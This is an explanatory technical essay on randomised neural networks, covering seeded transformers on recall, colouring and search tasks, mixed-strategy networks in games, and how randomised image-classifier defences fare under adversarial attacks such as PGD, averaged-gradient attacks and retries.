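It is unclear whether the vertices in the colouring experiment shared a seed. For recall, the table of settings specifies the same random bits on every token. For colouring, it lists a "single random floating point", which suggests one number for the whole ring. But in the general description of the architecture, each token has its own row of seed entries and each entry is drawn separately, which would give the ten vertices ten different numbers.

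The textbook algorithm in the paper's appendix needs a separate coin for each vertex. Each vertex selects itself with probability one half, and if two neighbours both select themselves, the one with the smaller number withdraws. With one common coin, all ten vertices would make the same choice unless they combined it with their own numbers.

The coordination argument works on either reading. A shared number lets the whole ring switch from one colouring rule to another. With separate numbers, neighbours still share most of their randomness, since each vertex can learn the numbers of five vertices and its neighbour can learn four of the same five. Only opposite vertices have no randomness in common, and they don't need to coordinate directly. The argument depends on the random numbers arriving before the vertices exchange information, whereas output sampling happens after the last exchange.

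This remains an inference. One could test it by giving each vertex a private random number after the last attention layer. If coordination explains the result, the seeded network should then lose its advantage.

### Where the results depart from the theory

Under average loss, theory predicts only a tie between fixed and random storage in the recall task, but the seeded networks became deterministic.

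The tie holds only for a network that switches cleanly between equally good storage rules. To produce such a network, training would have to build several complete rules and a way for the seed to choose among them, without any reward for doing so. Until then, the seed mostly adds noise, and cross-entropy (in the recall runs) and weight decay (in the colouring runs) push the network to ignore it. The collapse at q = 1 is therefore good evidence of what ordinary training does in these two set-ups, but a different starting point or loss might give a different result.

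The threshold in q is more puzzling. Suppose the ideal memory has room for five of 20 items and each failure has a loss of 1. The q-norm loss is then 0.75^(1/q) for a fixed rule and 0.75 at every q for random storage. At q = 2, the fixed rule's loss is already 0.87, while estimating the loss of random storage from only 30 seeds raises it to just 0.754. Randomising should help at any finite q above 1, so the optimal strategy does not explain why the recall network began to use its seed only around q = 16, or why the advantage in colouring appeared above q = 3.

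The course of training may explain this. While the network is learning to use the seed, the added noise makes it less reliable on items it already stores well. At q = 2, an input with a tenth of the worst input's loss still has a tenth of its weight in the gradient, so this damage affects training. At q = 16, the same input has only 10⁻¹⁵ of the worst input's weight, so the damage has practically no effect on training while the worst inputs improve.

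Another possible explanation is that linear attention, unlike the ideal memory, can store all 20 items faintly instead of five clearly, which evens out the losses without a seed. At moderate q, this might work about as well as random storage. To distinguish the two explanations, one could take a network trained at q = 100 and continue training it at q = 2. If it kept using its seed and had a lower loss than the networks trained at q = 2 from the start, the obstacle would lie in training.

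The graphs that compare different values of q show *average* loss, whatever objective the networks were trained on. In colouring, the seeded network has a lower average loss than the fixed-seed one above q = 3. This also appears to conflict with derandomisation, because randomness is not supposed to help average loss. But the two networks were trained at the same q, and neither was trained to minimise average loss. At least one frozen seed of the seeded network must do as well on average as the seeded network itself, so a deterministic network with an equally low average loss exists, but the fixed-seed training run did not find it. That run may have sacrificed average performance to do better on the hardest rings, which is less necessary with random seeds.

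### How demanding the tests were

The 95th percentile leaves out the worst 5 percent of inputs, which are the ones an attacker would look for. With 20 equally likely requests, a memory that always lost one particular item would fail on just 5 percent of inputs, and the 95th percentile might not show the failure. In the colouring task, it leaves out 9,072 of the 181,440 rings. Von Oswald and colleagues scored every possible ring, so they could have reported the worst one.

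Their histograms partly make up for this, since at high q they show no inputs with a success rate of zero. The histograms cover every ring for colouring, but only a sample of lists for recall, because 20 five-bit values can form 2¹⁰⁰ different lists. Nobody searched the trained networks' weights for lists that cause unusual interference in memory, although an oblivious adversary may do so. The recall experiment therefore shows better performance on the harder part of a random sample of lists, which is weaker than a worst-case guarantee.

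Voting also takes more computation than the deterministic baseline. The paper's introduction describes a vote among m predictions. If m is the same as in training, the network runs 30 times for each recall request and ten times for each ring, while the baseline runs once. In the recall task, each run also fills the memory from scratch. A fixed memory with room for five items could recover all 20 in four runs if it kept a different quarter of the list each time and the system knew which run to consult.

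The vote also doesn't depend on fresh randomness, since a large enough set of fixed seeds can replace it. *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* (2025) uses Leonard Adleman's classic argument of this kind to turn a randomised circuit into a deterministic neural network. If, for each ring, at least 60 percent of seeds gave the same valid colouring, some fixed set of 606 seeds would give the right majority on all 181,440 rings.

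A fairer baseline for the vote would be an equal number of separately trained deterministic networks, or one larger network with the same total computation. Von Oswald and colleagues tested neither on these tasks. Their comparison of single runs is fair in this respect, because the seeded and fixed-seed networks do the same amount of computation per prediction. The seeded network still does better on hard inputs, but training it takes roughly m times as much computation.

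The experiments provide little evidence about how the benefit depends on capacity. In the recall task, the network stayed the same size while the lists grew from 8 to 20 items, but longer lists also require longer keys and more tokens to process. In theory, the advantage of random storage grows with the memory until every item fits, and then vanishes. Testing this would require lists of a fixed length and memories of several sizes, including one with room for every item. The colouring task used one depth and one ring size, so it does not show whether a deeper network would stop using its seed.

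As of October 2026, neither experiment appears to have a published replication or a direct follow-up that varies these conditions. Computing power is hardly the obstacle, since von Oswald and colleagues estimate that the two tasks together took about a month on four consumer graphics cards. Anyone repeating the work would first have to settle some details of the set-up. For example, the recall settings give a token size of 15, but a token's value, key and seed add up to 35 numbers when the list has 20 items, and the table lists no input layer that would compress them.

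## Randomised agents in search tasks and games

The third task of von Oswald and colleagues requires a series of moves, rather than the single answer the network gives in the recall and colouring tasks. The worst-case input is a hiding place that is hard for the network to find.

### A hidden treasure on a small grid

The grid has five rows and five columns. The agent, a two-layer transformer, starts in the lower left corner and has 25 steps to find a treasure in an unknown cell. It then returns to the corner and gets another 25 steps, in which it can use what it has learned. Each step gives a reward of -0.1 until the agent reaches the treasure, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt.

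The agent receives randomness only once, as a vector of normally distributed numbers in the first token. It then always takes its most probable action, and each new position and reward becomes part of its input. Its observations don't depend on the treasure's location until it finds the treasure, so each random vector determines a complete search route.

Von Oswald and colleagues trained this agent on the exact worst case instead of a q-norm. They tried every treasure position with the agent's current strategy and chose the one with the lowest total reward, averaged over ten seeds. This is easy with 25 cells, but they acknowledge that it would be impractical in most real environments.

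They also avoided the usual policy-gradient methods, which sample actions during training and so add a second source of randomness. Instead, they used parameter-exploring policy gradients, a method that keeps a normal distribution for each network weight. It draws 300 complete sets of weights, scores each one, and shifts the mean and spread of the distributions towards the sets that scored well. It needs only the scores, not the gradient of the reward.

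The agent trained on average reward ignored its seed and always followed the same route. The agent trained on the worst case learned a collection of routes. It did much better than the first agent when the treasure was in the worst position, and almost as well on average. Averaged across seeds, it first visited each cell of the grid at roughly the same step. In the second attempt it went straight to the treasure.

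### What one coin toss can achieve

A calculation shows how large this benefit can be. If the agent first reaches the treasure at step t, and the treasure is d steps from the corner, the best total reward for the two attempts is

2.2 − 0.1 (t + d).

A fixed route reaches at most one new cell per step, so it cannot visit the last of the 24 other cells before step 24. That cell is at least one step from the corner, so any deterministic agent's worst-case reward is at most −0.3.

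Now suppose the agent follows a loop through every cell except the far corner, with a short side trip to that corner, and tosses a coin to choose the direction. Cells that come early in one direction come late in the other, so the mean search time is 13 steps for most cells and at most 14 for any.

| Search strategy | Average over positions | Worst position |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed route | 0.53 | −0.3 or lower |
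| Loop in a random direction | 0.48 | 0.2 |

One random bit therefore raises the worst-case reward by at least 0.5 and lowers the average by only 0.05. This matches the experiment, where the randomised agent lost little average reward.

This protection works only against an oblivious adversary. The agent's first step reveals the direction of the loop, so an opponent who could still move the treasure then would put it at the far end.

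The calculation also helps explain why training needed several seeds. Von Oswald and colleagues report that the agent remained robust and came close to the best average performance once they used about ten seeds per evaluation. With one seed, the worst position is chosen against a single route, as if the opponent knew the seed. The loop's worst search time is then 25 steps, compared with 24 for a good fixed route. With two seeds, the routes go in opposite directions and balance each other only half the time, so the worst search time averages 19.5 steps. With ten seeds it is about 16.

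Von Oswald and colleagues could not get the single-seed agent to train properly on the worst case, although they tried four values for each of three settings. Without this baseline, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the seed from that of the objective. The bound of −0.3 partly fills the gap, because it holds for every deterministic agent, however well trained.

The baseline may have failed because its objective rarely distinguished better candidates from worse ones. A fixed route that misses even one cell in both attempts gets a worst-case reward of −5, the penalty for 50 fruitless steps, and so does a route that misses ten. All 300 candidates in a population could easily have this score, and then no change to the weights looks better than another. With ten seeds, the score improves as soon as a few of the routes reach the worst cell. If this explanation is right, randomness made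 training easier as well as improving the best solution.

### When states look alike

In the grid world, randomness helped only under the worst-case objective. In some sequential problems, it also improves average performance, depending on what the agent can observe and remember.

The standard model is the *Markov decision process*. At each step the agent sees the current state and chooses an action, and the state and action determine the expected payoff and the probabilities of the next state. The agent tries to maximise the expected sum of payoffs, with a payoff k steps ahead multiplied by γ^k for some discount factor γ below 1. If there are finitely many states and actions, some deterministic policy is optimal, because the value of a random choice in any state is a weighted average of the values of the actions, and the best action is worth at least that average.

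This argument assumes that the agent can tell the states apart. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) gives a small example in which it cannot. The example has two states that look identical and two actions, A and B. In the first state, A gives a reward of R and leads to the second state, while B gives −R and leaves the state unchanged. In the second state the roles are reversed, so B gives R and leads back to the first.

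An agent without memory sees the same thing at every step. If it always chooses A, it earns R at most once and then gets stuck in the second state, where it loses R at every step. Always choosing B fails in the same way. An agent that tosses a fair coin at each step is right half the time in either state, so its expected payoff is zero.

With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the returns are as follows.

| Policy | Return |
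|---|---|
| Choose the right action in each state (requires telling them apart) | 10 |
| Alternate A and B, starting with the wrong one | 8 |
| Toss a coin at each step | 0 |
| Always choose A, starting in the better state | −8 |

Singh and colleagues point out that when γ is above ½, the gap between the coin and the best fixed action grows without limit as R increases. If both starting states are equally likely, the coin is better for every positive γ.

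This is consistent with the derandomisation result that some frozen seed is at least as good on average as a random one. The seed here is the whole sequence of coin tosses, so freezing it gives a fixed sequence of actions, such as A, B, A, B. Without a clock or a memory, the agent cannot follow that sequence.

A new random choice at each step helps the agent because it keeps it from repeating the same mistake forever. A single random bit, drawn at the start and kept throughout the run, would not help. The agent would then always choose A or always choose B, and both have an expected return of −9 when the starting states are equally likely.

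Randomness loses this advantage when the agent has memory. With one bit, the agent can alternate the two actions, which does far better than tossing a coin. In *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, Williams and Singh still see a practical reason to use random policies, since methods for estimating the hidden state are "notoriously expensive". Singh and colleagues add that the standard learning algorithms of the time searched for a deterministic policy, so they could not find the coin-tossing one.

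The treasure hunt also has a hidden state, but the transformer has access to everything that has happened since the start. A single route is therefore optimal on average, and the agent trained on average reward could not do better by using its seed.

### Networks that play mixed strategies

In games such as rock-paper-scissors, randomness helps even a player with perfect memory. In *Finding mixed-strategy equilibria of continuous-action games without gradients using randomized policy networks*, Martin and Sandholm trained networks with noise inputs on several such games.

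They measured success with NashConv, which is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to the best reply while everyone else's strategy stays the same. It is zero exactly when the strategies are in equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and ½ for a draw, two players who always show rock could each gain ½ by switching to paper, so NashConv is 1. It falls to 0.25 if both show rock half the time and each of the other hands a quarter of the time, and to zero if both choose evenly among the three.

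In the visibility game, two players each choose a point between 0 and 1. The player with the lower point scores the distance to the higher one, and the player with the higher point scores the distance to 1. The best choice is just above the other player's point, unless that point is so high that choosing 0 is better. For any two different fixed points, NashConv is at least ½. In the only equilibrium, both players choose at random between 0 and about 0.632, with higher points more likely, and each expects to score about 0.368. A deterministic network can't play this equilibrium because it always chooses the same point, but networks with noise inputs learned a distribution close to it, including the sharp cut-off at 0.632.

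The amount of noise also mattered. In Colonel Blotto, two players divide a budget among three battlefields, and whoever commits more to a battlefield wins it. Once a player has chosen two amounts, the third is fixed, so the possible divisions form a two-dimensional set. One noise number gave slightly better results than none but was too few to approximate the equilibrium, whereas two or more worked well.

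Martin and Sandholm explain this by noting that a smooth function of one number traces a curve, which cannot fill an area. A network could approximate an area with a tightly winding curve, but it would have to be large. The number of noise inputs needed depends on the dimension of the equilibrium strategy, not that of the action. In an auction of three chopsticks, where a bidder needs two for them to have any value, a bid consists of three numbers. The known equilibrium spreads the bids evenly over the surface of a tetrahedron, which is two-dimensional, and two noise numbers were enough. More noise than necessary can still help, since two or more numbers gave better results than one in the visibility game.

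These tests are fairly thorough for small games. Martin and Sandholm repeated each one 20 times and estimated NashConv by trying 100 possible replies, or 231 in Colonel Blotto. They report the scores only in plots. The networks had only two hidden layers of ten units, and each game was a single simultaneous move.

In *Finding Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium for Continuous Games through Deep Learning* (2019), Dou, Yan and colleagues had already used networks to turn uniform random numbers into mixed strategies. They report better results than earlier methods on three families of games, including Blotto. Their training objective, "local regret", measures how much each player could gain from a small change of strategy, so it can be zero even when a player could gain from a large change.

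Dou and colleagues prove that their method finds a true equilibrium if the players' costs are convex. But by Jensen's inequality, a player with a convex cost loses nothing by replacing a random action with its average. If the available actions also form a closed, bounded and convex set, the game has an equilibrium without randomness. The guarantee is therefore weakest for games that have no such equilibrium, which are the games where noise inputs matter most.

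### From single moves to poker

Noise inputs have not become the standard way to randomise in larger games. *Solving Infinite-Player Games with Player-to-Strategy Networks* (2025) uses them where mixed strategies may be necessary. But in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games*, Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) consider the approach hard to extend to large games with many moves. Their network instead outputs the centres, widths and weights of several bell curves, and a program draws an action from this mixture after the network has finished its computation.

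Several bell curves are necessary because a single one can't represent every mixture. If the equilibrium is to choose −1 or 1 with equal probability, a single bell curve either covers only one of these values or puts much of its weight on the useless values between them.

Kubíček and colleagues trained their network on two-player, no-limit Texas hold'em for four days, entirely by having it play against itself. It then played 900,000 hands against Slumbot, a program whose earlier version won the 2018 computer poker competition. It won an average of 13.5 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per hand, with a margin of error of 36.7 thousandths, so the two programs were about equally strong.

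A strategy that does well against one opponent may still be easy to exploit. Kubíček and colleagues also tested the network against a method designed to find weaknesses in poker strategies, and the method lost about 1.6 big blinds per hand. This gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because a better attack might win. In some of their smaller games, the attacker, itself a trained network, failed to find the best reply, so the estimated exploitability was negative, which is impossible for the true value.

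### An opponent that adapts and a dataset that does not

Minimising average loss over a fixed distribution gives a model no reason to use its seed. The players in these games also optimise an average, their expected payoff, but they learn to randomise because the distribution they average over keeps changing.

Take matching pennies, where the first player wins 1 if the two coins match and loses 1 otherwise. If the players show heads with probabilities p and q, the first player's expected payoff is

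(2p − 1)(2q − 1).

If q stays at 0.6, the payoff rises steadily with p, so the first player does best by always showing heads. A fixed dataset is like this opponent, because its inputs don't change when the model becomes predictable. A learning opponent responds by showing tails more often, which removes the first player's advantage. The first player therefore has a reason to be unpredictable only when the opponent adapts.

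Even training against an opponent that adapts does not guarantee that the network will randomise. In matching pennies, the players can keep adjusting to each other so that their probabilities of showing heads, p and q, circle around ½ without settling there. Depending on when training stops, the final network may show heads nearly every time and be easy to beat, even if heads and tails were equally common over the whole of training.

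One remedy is to keep many earlier versions of the network and draw one at random for each game, which amounts to a randomised ensemble. Kubíček and colleagues describe this as resource-intensive, and instead penalise each player for moving too far from a periodically updated reference strategy. The penalty damps the circling so that the final network is itself close to equilibrium. In Martin and Sandholm's games, having all the players improve their strategies at the same time was enough without either remedy.

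Another approach, used in *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent* (2019), is to update a strategy against its worst-case opponent at every step. When that opponent is too hard to compute, *ApproxED* (2023) trains networks to approximate it while training the strategy.

The grid-world experiment belongs to this last group. Although the treasure does not learn, the search over all 25 cells moves it to the worst cell for the agent each time the agent's strategy changes. The q-norm loss has a milder form of this effect, and the games between a classifier and an attacker also assume an opponent who responds.

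## Attack tests of models with added or learned noise

Researchers measure an image classifier's robustness by attacking it and reporting the share of altered images it still classifies correctly. A weak attack misses harmful alterations, so a defence can score well by making them hard to find. This is a particular risk with randomised defences, because most attacks follow the gradient of the loss and randomness makes the gradient noisy.

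### Noise with a trainable scale

Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, let training decide how much noise a network uses. By default, their method replaces each weight v in a layer with

ṽ = v + α·η,

where η is a fresh, normally distributed random number with mean zero and the same standard deviation as the layer's weights. (The printed formula for that standard deviation lacks a square and would always give zero.) Each layer has one coefficient α. At α = 0 the layer is deterministic, so the network can switch its noise off, much as a seeded transformer can ignore its seed.

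At each training step, the method treats the drawn values of η as constants, so the derivative of the loss with respect to α is the sum, over all weights in the layer, of η times the derivative of the loss with respect to ṽ. Gradient descent adjusts α along with the model's other parameters. Rakin and colleagues start each α at 0.25 and exempt it from weight decay, which would pull it towards zero.

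Under ordinary training, the noise coefficients fell close to zero. In a small 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, every coefficient ended between 0.001 and 0.009. The network classified 92 percent of unaltered images correctly but none of the attacked ones.

Rakin and colleagues put this down to overfitting, but it could happen without any. Small noise with standard deviation σ raises the average loss by roughly

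½ α²σ² (∂²L/∂v₁² + … + ∂²L/∂v_N²).

Near a minimum of the loss the sum in brackets is normally positive, so a smaller α gives a lower loss.

Some of the noise remained after adversarial training, which attacks the network at every training step and trains it on the altered images. The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves each colour value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, then clips the total change to a fixed limit, here 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The noise coefficient α ended between 0.05 and 0.77 in the first five layers and was at most 0.033 in the other fifteen. Only one coefficient finished above its starting value.

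Some noise may have remained because the images were attacked. PGD moves an image towards a peak of the loss, and a small random change away from a peak lowers the loss on average. Noise in the first layers acts much like such a change to the image itself, so this conjecture would also explain where the noise remained.

With the noise on, the network classified 45.9 percent of attacked images correctly, compared with 39.1 percent for the same architecture trained adversarially without noise. With the noise off at test time, accuracy under attack fell to about 31 percent. So training with noise had not made the underlying weights more robust, and the whole gain depended on noise during the test. Either the noise made the network harder to fool, or it only interfered with the attack's search for images that would fool it.

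Rakin and colleagues argued that their network's advantage did not come mainly from misleading gradients. The advantage held when PGD took up to 100 steps. The network also showed none of the five warning signs on a checklist for misleading gradients, such as a one-step attack doing better than a multi-step one.

### Why the attack must average over the noise

An attacker who has to choose the image before the noise is drawn wants to raise the *mean* loss over the noise. The gradient of the mean loss is the mean of the gradients for the separate draws, and the gradient for any one draw may point in a different direction. A fair test therefore estimates the mean gradient from several draws at every step of the attack, a method called expectation over transformation.

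Suppose the gradient for one colour value has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5 between draws. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, and the sign from a single draw is correct 58 percent of the time. If each step moves the value by 2, up to a limit of 8 in either direction, wrong steps often undo right ones. On average, the value ends up less than 4 in the harmful direction, however many steps the attack takes. If the attack averages 25 draws at each step, the sign is correct 84 percent of the time and the value ends up at about 7.5 on average.

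In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) applied this test to parametric noise on ImageNet, a large photo dataset. They trained networks adversarially with and without noise, then attacked each with ten steps of PGD and five restarts. They averaged over 25 noise draws per step for a ResNet-50 on 100 classes, and over five for DeiT-S, a transformer, on all 1,000 classes. The table gives accuracy under attack, in percent, for networks with one noise coefficient per layer.

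| Network and limit per colour value | No noise | Noise, single gradients | Noise, averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 65.4 | 70.3 | 62.7 |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 50.9 | 60.6 | 44.5 |
| DeiT-S, 2/255 | 42.3 | 44.8 | 40.6 |
| DeiT-S, 4/255 | 27.2 | 31.1 | 25.9 |

Popovic and colleagues tested sixteen noisy networks. Each did better than its noise-free baseline under ordinary PGD, but worse once the attack averaged its gradients. They concluded that a model can pass the five-point checklist and still have misleading gradients.

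The noisy networks may have ended up less robust because the noise also weakened the attack used in training. They classified unaltered images more accurately (82.0 percent against 78.1 for the ResNet-50 at the higher limit), as expected of networks trained against weaker attacks.

### Paying the network to keep its noise

Jeddi, Shafiee and colleagues (2020), in *Learn2Perturb*, had a different complaint about parametric noise, which was that it fades. In their own runs its average size fell close to zero as adversarial training went on, so the result depended on when one stopped. Their method adds noise to the outputs of a layer instead of its weights, with a separate scale θ for each output, and it has three devices to keep θ up:

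- **A reward for noise.** The training loss includes the term −γ√θ/τ, where γ is a small constant and τ grows slowly during training.
- **A floor.** Any θ that falls below a fixed minimum goes back up to it.
- **Alternating updates.** One step adjusts the weights with the noise scales held fixed, and the next adjusts the scales with the weights held fixed.

The square root matters because its slope grows without limit as θ approaches zero. If noise costs the classifier ½cθ² in added loss, the total is lowest at

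θ = (γ / 2τc)^(2/3),

which is above zero however harmful the noise is. Noise that persists under this objective is therefore no evidence that the classifier benefits from it. Von Oswald and colleagues had no such reward, so when their networks used the seed, it was because doing so lowered the task loss.

On CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network, Jeddi and colleagues report 56.1 percent accuracy under PGD, compared with 49.4 for parametric noise and 43.9 for adversarial training alone. When the attack averaged 80 draws per step, their method scored 53.3 percent and parametric noise 48.7. They do not say which network they used for this second test, but if it was the same one, averaging lowered accuracy by 2.8 points for their method and 0.7 for parametric noise, and both still beat adversarial training alone.

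That is hard to reconcile with the ImageNet results for parametric noise. The datasets and training procedures differ, and Jeddi and colleagues ran PGD for only seven steps. These papers don't show whether the gain on CIFAR-10 would hold under a longer averaged attack with restarts.

Strong noise also lowers accuracy. In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 only at test time reduced a network's accuracy to the level of random guessing. Training with noise restored its accuracy. Raising the standard deviation to 0.07 made the network more robust but less accurate on unaltered images.

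### Boosted adversarial training

A randomised ensemble uses a much simpler kind of randomness, picking one classifier from a short list. Pinot and colleagues built an ensemble of two classifiers. They trained the first adversarially, attacked it, and trained the second in the ordinary way on the images altered by the attack. For each prediction, the ensemble uses the first classifier with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2.

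On CIFAR-10, the ensemble classified 55 percent of attacked images correctly, compared with 42 percent for a single adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 40 and 26 percent. Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell from 83 to 80 percent. The attack took 100 steps and averaged exactly over the two classifiers, so sampling error did not weaken it.

The CIFAR-10 figure of 0.55, measured with the averaged attack, was nevertheless too high. An attacker can ignore the second classifier and attack only the first, which will be right 42 percent of the time if it is as robust as the baseline. Even if the second is then right on every image, the ensemble's accuracy is only 0.8 × 0.42 + 0.2 = 0.536. The averaged attack was therefore weaker than one that ignores part of the ensemble.

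### Where the averaged attack goes wrong

The averaged attack raises the mean loss, but the test measures the error rate, and with an ensemble the first can rise without the second. Suppose an ensemble picks one of two classifiers at random, an image sits at the origin of a plane, and the attacker can move it a distance of 1. One classifier errs if the first coordinate exceeds 0.9, and the other errs if the second coordinate does. Moving the image the full distance along either axis fools one classifier, so the attack works half the time. The averaged gradient points along the diagonal, and a step of length 1 in that direction ends at about (0.71, 0.71), where both classifiers are still right, so the ensemble appears perfectly robust.

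If the two gradients point in opposite directions, they can cancel, and the attack leaves the input unchanged. This would happen in the earlier example of points on a line, where moving a point left fools one classifier and moving it right fools the other.

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* proves that the problem is general for ensembles of linear classifiers with two classes. Each step of the averaged attack is the same as a step of ordinary PGD against a linear classifier that need not belong to the ensemble, so the attack may miss a successful alteration even when one exists.

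The paper replaces it with an attack called ARC, which takes the classifiers one at a time, starting with the one most likely to be chosen. For each, ARC estimates the distance and direction to the nearest decision boundary and adds just enough to the current alteration to cross it, if the limit allows. It keeps the change only if the ensemble's expected accuracy does not rise. For linear classifiers with two classes, ARC provably finds a harmful alteration whenever one exists and all the classifiers were right before the attack, though it may not find the most harmful one. For deep networks, ARC repeats the procedure with linear approximations and has no such guarantee.

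The table shows the percentage accuracy under attack of ensembles built with Pinot and colleagues' method. Attacks could change each colour value by at most 8/255, or 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Network and dataset | Single network, PGD | Ensemble, averaged attack | Ensemble, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 45.7 | 61.1 | 40.7 |
| WideResNet-28-4, CIFAR-10 | 51.9 | 63.9 | 48.7 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 22.3 | 33.4 | 17.5 |
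| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 24.3 | 35.9 | 19.5 |

Under ARC, the ensemble was less accurate than the single network for all five architectures and all four datasets tested. This comparison uses different attacks for the two, which might be unfair to the ensemble. But the paper also ran ARC on ensembles with different mixing probabilities, and accuracy was always highest when the first classifier had a probability of 1, which amounts to using that classifier alone.

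Adding ten random restarts to the averaged attack made it less effective, raising the measured accuracy of the ResNet-20 ensemble from 61.1 to 63.0 percent. The restarts select the alteration with the highest mean loss, but that alteration can fool fewer classifiers than one with a lower mean loss.

Ensembles designed for diversity lost even more accuracy. In one set of three networks trained with a method called DVERGE, each network resisted about 87 percent of the alterations aimed at the others but none of those aimed at itself. Choosing one of the three with equal probability gave 43.4 percent accuracy under the averaged attack and 14.9 percent under ARC.

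### When an ensemble does help

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, followed up their own attack by asking what a sound ensemble would need. Let η₁ and η₂ be the adversarial risks of two classifiers. Let P be the share of examples on which the attacker can fool either one, but never both with the same alteration. Randomising beats the better classifier exactly when

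P > |η₁ − η₂|,

and the best choice is then a fair coin, with a risk of ½(η₁ + η₂ − P).

P cannot exceed the smaller of the two risks, so the risk of choosing between the classifiers by coin flip is at least half of the larger one. In boosted adversarial training, the attacker can fool the second classifier on every example, so η₂ = 1. The ensemble is therefore right at most half the time, unless the first classifier alone does better than that. This rules out the 55 percent accuracy reported in 2020, even without a new attack.

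With more classifiers, sorted from lowest to highest risk, the ensemble's risk is at least the smallest of η₁, η₂/2, η₃/3 and so on, and at most that of the worst member. So an ensemble of equally robust classifiers cannot be worse than one of them. Averaging their outputs instead does not guarantee this.

BARRE, the training method that Dbouk and Shanbhag derive from this, starts with one adversarially trained network. Each new network begins as a copy of the previous one and trains on attacks against the whole ensemble, including itself. This keeps the new network's own risk low, whereas Pinot and colleagues trained their second classifier only to resist attacks on the first. BARRE also periodically recomputes the best mixing probabilities. For three classifiers it only has to compare ten candidate sets of probabilities, and for larger ensembles it uses gradient steps, which work because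 the risk is a convex function of the probabilities.

The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a version of ARC, in percent. The ensembles have five members, or four for ResNet-18.

| Method | ResNet-20 | MobileNetV1 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adversarially trained network | 42.0 | 46.2 | 48.7 |
| Random choice among independently trained ones | 45.8 | 49.6 | 51.4 |
| BARRE | 47.4 | 49.9 | 52.1 |

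These gains are modest, but they hold up against the attack that broke the earlier ensembles. Most of the improvement comes from choosing at random among networks that differ only in their starting weights, which needs no special method. Five classifiers with the same risk as the single ResNet-20 could in theory reach 88 percent, far above these results. But an alteration that fools one network usually fools the others too, so P stays small.

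The better argument for these ensembles is that they need less computation per prediction. Four ResNet-18 networks trained with MRBoost, a method for ensembles that average their outputs, reached 52.2 percent, about the same as BARRE's 52.1. But the averaging ensemble runs all four networks for each prediction, while BARRE runs one. Both must keep four networks in memory.

### Retries

All these figures assume that the attacker submits each altered image once. The gain from resubmitting the same input, called the Nag Factor, can be large. If the model uses fresh randomness each time and an image has a 10 percent chance of fooling it per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent.

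If a model misclassifies every image on a tenth of the random draws, its average accuracy is 90 percent, and an attacker can succeed by retrying. The average is also 90 percent if the model always misclassifies a tenth of the images and never the rest, but then retrying gains the attacker nothing. A randomised model's average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well it resists an attacker who keeps trying.

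Randomised ensembles do badly against repeated attempts. If an alteration fools one of five equally likely classifiers, at least one of 20 attempts will succeed with a probability of nearly 99 percent. With unlimited attempts, the attacker succeeds on every example where he can fool any member, so the ensemble's accuracy cannot exceed that of its least robust member. BARRE's ResNet-20 ensemble includes the original adversarially trained network, whose accuracy under attack is 42.0 percent. The ensemble's accuracy would therefore drop from 47.4 percent to 42.0 or less, making the single network the better defence.

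The defender can respond in several ways, each with a drawback:

- **Voting.** If each draw is wrong with probability 0.1, a majority of 11 draws is wrong at most 0.03 percent of the time, and 20 attempts then succeed with a probability of about 0.6 percent. The vote needs 11 times the computation, which cancels the main advantage of a randomised ensemble, and it backfires on inputs where most draws are wrong.
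- **Limiting attempts.** A cap of five reduces the attacker's chance from 88 to 41 percent. Lucas and colleagues point out that the persistent attacker may be a group, so a cap on each account would not be enough.
- **Tying the seed to the input.** A system could compute the seed from the image and a secret key, so that the same image always got the same answer. Changing one pixel would produce a new seed, however, and another attempt.

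### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing classifies an image by a vote over noisy copies of it. Lucas and colleagues tested how well this protects against an attacker who only resubmits unaltered images. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and divided them into groups of n, counting each group's vote as one attempt. For every n they tried, including the 100 used in the original method, repeated attempts lowered accuracy below that of a version that reused the same n noise patterns every time.

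They also ran PGD against both versions. With about five or more copies, fixed noise patterns were as robust as fresh ones, so the protection came from combining several nearby predictions and did not depend on the noise being unpredictable. The result was similar for a defence that cleans up a noisy image with an energy-based model.

DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model before classification, supports their argument less well. It scored 88 percent with fresh noise but 67 percent with a single fixed pattern. Alternating between two patterns gave 83 percent, and three patterns were enough to match fresh noise. The 21-point loss with a single pattern is large, although Lucas and colleagues stress that the fixed version keeps most of the robustness. Part of the loss may be an artefact of the attack, since with alternating patterns the attack uses a gradient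 computed on one pattern to change an image that is then processed with another.

Smoothing has something that none of the other defences here can offer, a mathematical guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the standard version in 2019. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the base classifier gives the right class on a share p of noisy copies. If an attacker moves the image by a distance d, that share is still at least

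Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The reason is that moving the image only shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap. The right class keeps its majority as long as d is below σΦ⁻¹(p).

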